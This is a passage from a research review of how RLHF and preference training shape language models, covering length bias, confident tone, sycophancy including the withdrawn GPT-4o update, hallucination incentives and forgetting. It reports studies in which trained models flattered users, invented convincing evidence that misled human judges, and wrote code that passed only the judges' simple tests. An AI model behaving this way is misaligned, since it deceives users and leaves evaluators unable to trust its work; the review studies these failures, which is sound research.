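They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close an answer was to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the fine-tuned starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary PPO. It won 64 percent of the time on the conversations, compared with 63 percent for PPO, and 59 percent on the technical questions, compared with 58 percent. Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the answers to 500 prompts per task. The results therefore reflect the preferences of language models, which may favor length more than people do.

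Length alone didn't win these comparisons, however. On the general questions, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens per answer. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

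Raters are only partly responsible for the growth in length. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet the reward model's scores on the general questions correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6 percent of the time, down from 61.5 percent. It had relied mainly on length and learned little else about what people preferred. A better reward model trained on the same choices might not have this problem.

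### Confidence

People do like longer answers, up to the point where the answers start to repeat themselves, according to Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Their main experiment varied tone. They told five models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The authors checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

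| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The authors checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the rise they found, from 12.5 to 24.6 percent of answers containing errors, amounts to perhaps eight answers and could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and the authors' error rates on assertive answers is too large to be chance, although the authors were not independent judges.

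In a separate experiment with 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less. Crowdworkers would probably have penalised factual errors more if they had noticed them more often, but checking a fact means searching for it, which takes longer than spotting a refusal.

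Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the tone caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model trained with on-policy RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

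### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature influenced which answer people preferred. No feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest influences, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

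They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each prompt, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers still tended to choose the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

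The reward model used for Claude 2 scored corrections higher when they included an explanation. It scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction for 95 percent of all the misconceptions. When the correction was explained, the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Many benchmarks ask for a bare answer, so a model trained on such rewards could lose points on them even when it has learned the correct answer.

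A model's tendency to agree with users can hardly lower its score on an ordinary benchmark, because exam questions contain no opinion to agree with. When Sharma and colleagues added one by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest fall in Llama 2. A model can therefore be much less reliable in conversation than on a benchmark.

Later work suggests that preference data is a less important cause of sycophancy than it had seemed. Sharma and colleagues had already found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three families of open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy came from base training and supervised fine-tuning, and on most of the tests preference training often added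 little or nothing. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were for supervised fine-tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a raw count of agreeing answers overstates the harm.

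Preference signals can still do damage if developers give them too much weight. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

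OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Neither the users' ratings nor the test scores showed that the model had become worse, and none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

### Familiar phrasing

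Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the measure of familiarity is how probable a base model finds an answer. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for both correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful. To describe this, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

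$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+u(x,y)$$

plus a noise term, where $u$ is an answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution for RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

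Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 66, 24 and 11 percent. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the first joke's share rises to 92 percent. Because the bias breaks ties between equally good answers, even a reward model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would make the answers more uniform.

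The estimates of $\alpha$ can't be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The pairs were also matched on correctness but not on clarity or relevance, so part of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing. Nor does the bias always lead to uniform answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary their answers more than the human data they should match, and that the training stage at which diversity falls most differs between model families.

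When a question has one right answer, a bias towards familiar text would help if the familiar answer is right and hurt if it is a popular misconception. Zhang and colleagues also found that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing, so training had suppressed most of the variety without erasing it.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

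Longer, more confident answers would do little harm if people could still tell which ones were right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's ability to do this on reading comprehension and programming tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a reading task, in which it chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained it against two different reward models. One learned from people's general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other learned from people who judged arguments about such passages without a time limit. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to hard problems, each with about 34 automatic tests. It received a reward of 1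 for passing the two easiest tests, a rule meant to imitate how people check code.

Thirty-five people from a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced them. Accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but approval rose in all three settings:

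| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

When the untimed judgements were the reward, the people judging the answers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes for both models and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). In every setting, at least 71 percent of judges made more mistakes after RLHF.

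Judges' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to see. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. After RLHF, the programs were also harder to read, and they passed the few simple tests that judges wrote. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent but often failed the first test a judge tried.

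To check whether reinforcement learning itself was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on perfect rewards, given only for choosing the right option or passing every test. These models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Ordinary users are often in the same position, unlike careful experts. The models were also small by today's standards, and the figures for wrong answers come from only about 100 questions per setting. In the programming experiment, the training reward came from an automatic check rather than human preferences, so that result shows that a weak check can have the same effect.

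After RLHF, people in the study were worse at noticing the model's mistakes, but its accuracy on the trained tasks didn't fall, even though the study is often cited as evidence that RLHF makes models worse. A developer who relied on such people's ratings would see progress where there was none. This is a different problem from the drop in InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

### Better raters, better instructions

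Ratings and test scores can differ because benchmarks don't measure everything users want, and not only because raters make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 percent of the time. The FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the much smaller set of written demonstrations, so training on test-like tasks was a poor substitute for training on the kinds of requests users make.

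Clearer instructions may reduce raters' mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when they had checked the answer for those errors first. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained raters and combining several opinions, but didn't test either. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports using experts, because some of them noticed a problem that ordinary users' ratings had missed, though none identified it as sycophancy.

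Giving judges more time doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misleading answers. The reading model whose reward came from untimed judgements misled people about as much as the one trained on general preferences. One likely reason is that the untimed judges had assessed arguments by people and GPT-4, so the reward model wasn't trained on the kinds of argument the new model would learn to make. Collecting new judgements of the model's own answers might have helped.

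Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The model then picked consistently less sycophantic answers, but it still fell well short of a perfect judge. AI assistants that criticise answers or debate each other could also help raters, but Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested them on errors that are hard to spot, which matter most here. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to core training and to the standing instructions the model receives. The results in *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggest that changing the preference stage alone may not be enough, and the paper recommends selecting data more carefully at every stage.

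### Tasks that no rater saw

These biases all enter training through the prompts that people rated. InstructGPT's prompts included hardly any translation, and Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. Raters are therefore very unlikely to have rewarded confident but wrong translations, so any damage RLHF did to InstructGPT's translations probably came from training on other tasks, which changed the same weights.

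Studies of raters can show that a reward favours long answers to chat prompts, but not whether a model trained on that reward will also write long answers to reading questions, or read less accurately. Even perfect raters wouldn't rule out a loss in task performance, because their judgements of chat answers contain no information about how the model should translate.

To find out whether raters' mistakes cause the loss of ability, one could train the same model on the same prompts, once with a flawed reward and once with a perfect one, then test both versions on unrelated tasks. If only the first version lost ability, the raters' mistakes would be the cause. If both did, the cause would be training on a narrow set of prompts. Wen and colleagues trained both kinds of model but tested them only on the tasks they were trained on.

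## The cost and the limits of human demonstrations

Developers added comparisons to training on human-written answers for reasons of cost and quality, even though raters make mistakes. Comparisons save time, though less than one might expect from how many are collected. Some also argue that imitation teaches a model to make things up. This is partly right, because supervised fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't know can make it less accurate, but developers can prevent much of this without reinforcement learning.

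### Writing and comparing

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI paper, estimated how long people take to write summaries and to compare them. People needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. When they made three comparisons per passage, the average time for each fell to 1.8 minutes, including reading. At these speeds, a person can write about 9 summaries or make 33 comparisons in an hour.

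But a comparison carries much less information than a demonstration. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, while a written summary could convey thousands. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs but conveys at most about 18.5 bits, rather than 36, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders.

The same caution applies to InstructGPT's numbers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so there were roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap so much that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. They had to process all the pairs from each prompt at once.

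Even so, in the book project, reinforcement learning on comparisons outperformed imitation, and its advantage was clearer when measured per hour of human work. Presumably much of the information in a written summary concerns its exact wording, which readers don't care about.

Comparisons also go out of date, because a reward model trained on them can quickly become less accurate as the language model's answers change. For this reason, Meta collected the comparisons for its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models in weekly batches, more than a million in total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons and new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta also encouraged annotators to improve the answer they had preferred, by editing it or telling the model what to change. An edited answer can serve as a demonstration, and editing is probably quicker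 than writing one from scratch.

Supervised fine-tuning takes less computation than RLHF, but both take little compared with the original training of the model. Computation is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and RLHF with ordinary text mixed in took 60, about 12 times as much. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

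Prices for human work are harder to find. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to annotate one example. In the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that cost $1.75 an hour to rent. The computing therefore cost less than $0.0002 per example, and the human work cost thousands of times as much. But the estimate doesn't separate writing answers from comparing them, and a careful answer to a difficult question would cost far more than a dollar.

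Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT model 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons added something. But InstructGPT was also trained on more human data and with more computing. The result doesn't show how well the SFT model would have done if OpenAI had spent the same money on more demonstrations.

### Recognising a better answer than one can write

Someone who can't write a good poem may still know which of two poems is better. If a model only imitates human demonstrations, the skill of the people who wrote them limits what it can learn, whereas training on comparisons can reward answers that none of those people could have written.

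*WebGPT* (2021) provides some evidence for this. OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by imitating people who used a web browser. The model then wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56 percent of the time. This is a small margin, and the test used the same kind of human comparison that had trained the reward model, so it shows that people liked the selected answers more, which isn't quite the same as the answers being more accurate.

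Training InstructGPT's SFT model for more than one pass through the data made it worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but raters liked its answers more. How well a model predicts a writer's words is evidently a poor measure of how well its answers give people what they want.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training against a reward model should work better than learning directly from the same preferences. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. The derivation of DPO also implies that every reward model has a matching language model that fits the preferences equally well. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same solution if training is perfect and both kinds of model can represent the same functions.

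In practice they found a gap between two ways of training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The first used DPO on a fixed set of human preferences. In the second, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same preferences ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The second method also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human data.

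Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, to use their example, recognising a good route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model can therefore learn its task from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, instead of among all possible language models.

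Two findings fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, which suggests that checking is the easier task. Nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts barely helped, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more data.

The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which shrank the advantage to about 1 point at best. They then replaced the preferences with a score for word overlap with a human-written summary, and the advantage disappeared. A checker would need to know the human summary to compute this score, and could then simply write that summary itself. The models hadn't reached the highest possible score, since another pass of ordinary DPO still raised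 it slightly.

These are good tests, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, but both methods in their experiments learned from preferences, so they didn't compare learning from preferences with learning from demonstrations. If they are right, reinforcement learning should help least with very short answers, like those that DROP and SQuADv2 require.

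### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes a different argument, based on a talk by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers. The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, but not to creative writing or questions about a text in the prompt.

Suppose a contractor answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the base model already has this fact, imitation teaches it to use facts it already has, as intended. If it doesn't, training still makes "Hubbard County" more likely. The model might simply memorise this answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it might learn to answer unfamiliar questions about places with the name of a plausible county. The contractor can't avoid this, because nobody knows which facts the model has.

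In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer. Invented answers are usually wrong and receive low scores, so the model should learn to answer only when it has the fact. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores −2.2 on average, so abstaining is better. Guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

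Goldberg acknowledges that a model can't be rewarded for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so it first needs some supervised examples, and it may then say it too often. Copying another model's answers also causes a problem because the two models know different facts. The copy may learn to make up answers to questions that only the original can answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered.

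A reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's results are evidence against his argument. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, OpenAI's SFT models made things up less often than its PPO models. Another reader replied that this figure combines three model sizes, and that the SFT model did better only at the largest size, by a small margin. A better reply is that Goldberg's argument doesn't cover these tasks, because they come with a text. On TruthfulQA, where the model does answer from memory, the largest PPO model scored higher than the SFT model. But many of the test's questions elicit popular misconceptions, so it doesn't isolate facts the model has never learned.

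In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the supervised half of the argument directly. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

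The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance peaked, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions had fallen. The relationship was close to linear:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

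Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

With only unknown facts in the training set, the damage was much greater. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at the peak to 55.8 percent after 50 passes. The model may have lost these facts or only stopped using them. The damage extended to other kinds of questions. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

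This supports the claim that imitation can teach a model to answer wrongly, but not that reinforcement learning is the only remedy. Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". These are the results at the peak for a training set that was half unknown:

| Label on unknown facts | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
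|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The second model gave far fewer wrong answers. But a benchmark that counts only correct answers would score it almost 7 points lower, even though most people would consider it more reliable.

Goldberg's premise that nobody knows which facts a model has is too strong, because repeated questioning gives a usable estimate. This takes a lot of computation, though. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their dataset. They also tested only one model on short factual questions and didn't try reinforcement learning, so their study can't show whether it causes fewer invented answers than training on demonstrations.

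The mechanism is also uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which names from newly learned facts became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model could then give wrong answers by inserting those names, even if it has not learned to guess in general.

### Why models guess without any demonstrations

Base models make things up before anyone fine-tunes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. They consider how well the model's probabilities could sort a mixture of valid statements and random errors. If $e_{\text{check}}$ is the share it would sort wrongly, the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

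$$e_{\text{generate}}\ge 2\,e_{\text{check}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small in base models. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the fraction is small too. A base model that would sort 10 percent of such statements wrongly should therefore generate errors at least about 20 percent of the time. In this sense, too, generating is harder than checking.

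The theory gives a simpler estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model makes these errors before it is trained on contractors' demonstrations, which can add to them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating because of how people grade them. On most benchmarks a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data and methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

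This weakens Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, which depends on a wrong answer earning a lower reward than no answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as it often is with automatic checks, guessing is also the best policy under reinforcement learning. Rewards based on human judgement have a similar weakness when raters don't notice errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four, but it also reduced accuracy. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that the model can guess on an exam and abstain when an error would be serious. When scored with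 such penalties, GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, beat o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. O4-mini had been slightly ahead on accuracy alone.

### Demonstrations written by models

By 2026, many developers had models write most of their demonstrations. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on 2.3 million supervised examples, far more than a team of contractors the size of InstructGPT's could have written. Qwen3's developers used the model's own answers after filtering them. In 2024, Llama 3's developers had already combined human work with examples from their latest models. These developers publish their training methods, and companies that don't may still buy more human writing.

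*Balancing the Budget* puts the cost of annotation by a model at $0.001 to $0.01 per example, between 50 and 1,000 times less than the 2021 estimate for a person. Comparing takes a third as long as writing, but this hardly matters when a model can do both for less than a cent.

Human work is still useful where models fail. *TimeWarp* (2026) had GPT-5 produce demonstrations of website tasks by following plans that people had corrected. Correcting the plans took people 27 seconds per task, compared with almost 2 minutes to record a demonstration themselves, and 757 of 768 attempts succeeded. In a smaller trial without the corrections, only 60 to 70 percent of attempts succeeded. People corrected each plan once and could reuse it for every version of a site.

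Models can also replace human raters. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human raters agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs of answers. They agreed with model raters about as often, and in one case 90 percent of the time. The model raters agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, which could be a weakness if they all make the same errors.

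Cheap demonstrations therefore remove most of the original cost argument for comparisons, but the arguments about quality and knowledge remain. The teacher model's skill now limits imitation, as the contractor's skill did before, and a student model may still lack facts that its teacher has. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers addressed this second problem by keeping their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had already learned.

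## Attempts to recover or prevent the lost performance

Models can often regain lost performance with very little extra training, which suggests that fine-tuning frequently leaves an ability intact but unused. The clearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on invented facts. Researchers working on RLHF and DPO have mostly tried to limit the drop in performance by mixing old and new weights, leaving out some of the preference data, or removing the parts of each update that conflict with older skills. These methods help, but they rarely show whether the ability survived fine-tuning.

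### What a recovery can prove

If a model translates well before preference training and badly afterwards, but a different prompt restores the good translations, the ability almost certainly survived. The ability also survived in InstructGPT's supervised model, which recovered all of its lost performance on DROP when the prompt included sample passages.

Mixing the weights of the old and new models is a weaker test of whether the new model can still translate well, because the mixture's good translations may come from the old model's weights. But mixing can show whether the gain in raters' approval can be separated from the loss in translation. If the mixed model translates nearly as well as the old one, and raters like it nearly as much as the new one, then much of the change that damaged translation wasn't needed to please raters.

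Retraining is harder to interpret because it could teach the skill again. If a few steps restore the skill, and the same steps would not have taught it to a model that never had it, the ability almost certainly survived. If the model needs as much training as one that never had the skill, the skill was more likely erased, though better-chosen examples might have worked faster. The clearest approach is to retrain the model on some facts and test it on others.

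### Facts that a model keeps but doesn't use

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which changing the prompt restored abilities that a model had seemed to lose. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" that made the underlying abilities look different but rarely changed them. When they fine-tuned a model further on a task that needed an old ability, it began using that ability again within a few steps. They warn that developers can remove a model's safety training in the same way, by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

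In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model really forgets. They trained a model from scratch on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 fine-tuning steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

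To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training, fine-tuned each briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining could restore the habit of answering such questions, but it couldn't supply the facts needed for the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96 percent in copies from the end of training. Without retraining, the final model scored about 20 percent, so only about 4 of the roughly 80 points it had lost reflect missing facts. If anything, this comparison understates the recovery, because the scores after retraining required the whole answer to be right, while the others counted only its first token.

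Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They conclude from the direction of the weight changes that the first 150 steps mainly undid what the model had learned about answering the original questions. The lowest layers seemed especially important, so they left those layers unchanged during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy from 11 to 44 percent, which is still far from a full recovery. No other remedy that didn't use the old data exceeded 22 percent.

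In one of Palit and colleagues' experiments, a model's recall of old facts partly recovered without any retraining on them. They trained the model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people. When the new answers resembled those of both sets, the model slowly forgot both. When they resembled only B's, recall of A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The recovered facts must therefore have survived the collapse.

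A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern. It represents the subject of each fact as

$$k_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all subjects share, $e_i$ is the part unique to subject $i$, and $\rho$ sets how much they have in common. Learning new facts then moves the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact $a$ at approximately the same rate:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\rho\,\bar\delta$$

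Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Because it doesn't depend on $a$, all the old facts shift together.

Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 6, the runner-up among A's answers scores 2, and the best of B's answers scores 3. If the shift adds 5 to all of B's answers, the best of them scores 8, and the model wrongly gives that answer. But the right answer is still well ahead of A's other answers, so removing the shift would restore it. In the small model, the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal states at a fixed size, reverses the shift once the model has learned the new facts. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline.

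Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift in a model trained on the biographies and the collapse did not occur, which confirmed that the shift causes it. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts. Preference training might hide abilities in a similar way if it pushes all answers in a common direction, such as towards longer sentences, but these experiments only tested training on new facts.

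### Passing and lasting errors under DPO

Yuan's DPO experiment gives some evidence that preference training also causes a mixture of passing and lasting damage. On the task that lost 30 points, replying with one of five category labels, the model got 93.8 percent right before DPO. These are the averages over eight runs of 180 steps:

| Training step | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
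|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 24–30 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 84–98 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 112–138 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 180 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the invalid labels were made up in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". They peaked midway through training, while valid but wrong labels kept increasing. At the end, invalid labels accounted for at most about a third of the lost points, so a more forgiving scoring program would not remove most of this loss. It did remove the apparent collapse on the extraction task.

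The wrong labels could still reflect a bias towards certain categories rather than an inability to tell them apart. Yuan didn't try to restore the lost accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The final scores also ranged from 49 to 77 percent across runs, even though every run started from the same model.

On a third task, writing a call to a software tool, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Of the 45 errors that DPO introduced across the eight runs, 35 were wrong company tickers, which the model had to fill in freely, and only 7 were wrong tools. The preference data included 171 pairs about choosing the right tool, so including a task in the data may mainly protect the parts that the pairs cover.

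### Different algorithms, different internal changes

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of models before and after preference training with PPO, DPO and four newer algorithms (SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO). They applied each algorithm to three open, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. To compare two models, they trained a crosscoder, which describes the internal states of both with a common set of features. It shows which features the models share and which have become weaker, stronger or different in direction.

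All six algorithms preserved most of the original features. Sixteen of the 18 trained models also scored within 0.3 points of their starting model on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model graded out of 10. Both exceptions came from ORPO, which lowered the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 5.41. The third model, SmolLM, fell only from 4.84 to 4.70 under ORPO, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the two large drops. Settings that suited one model may have been wrong for another.

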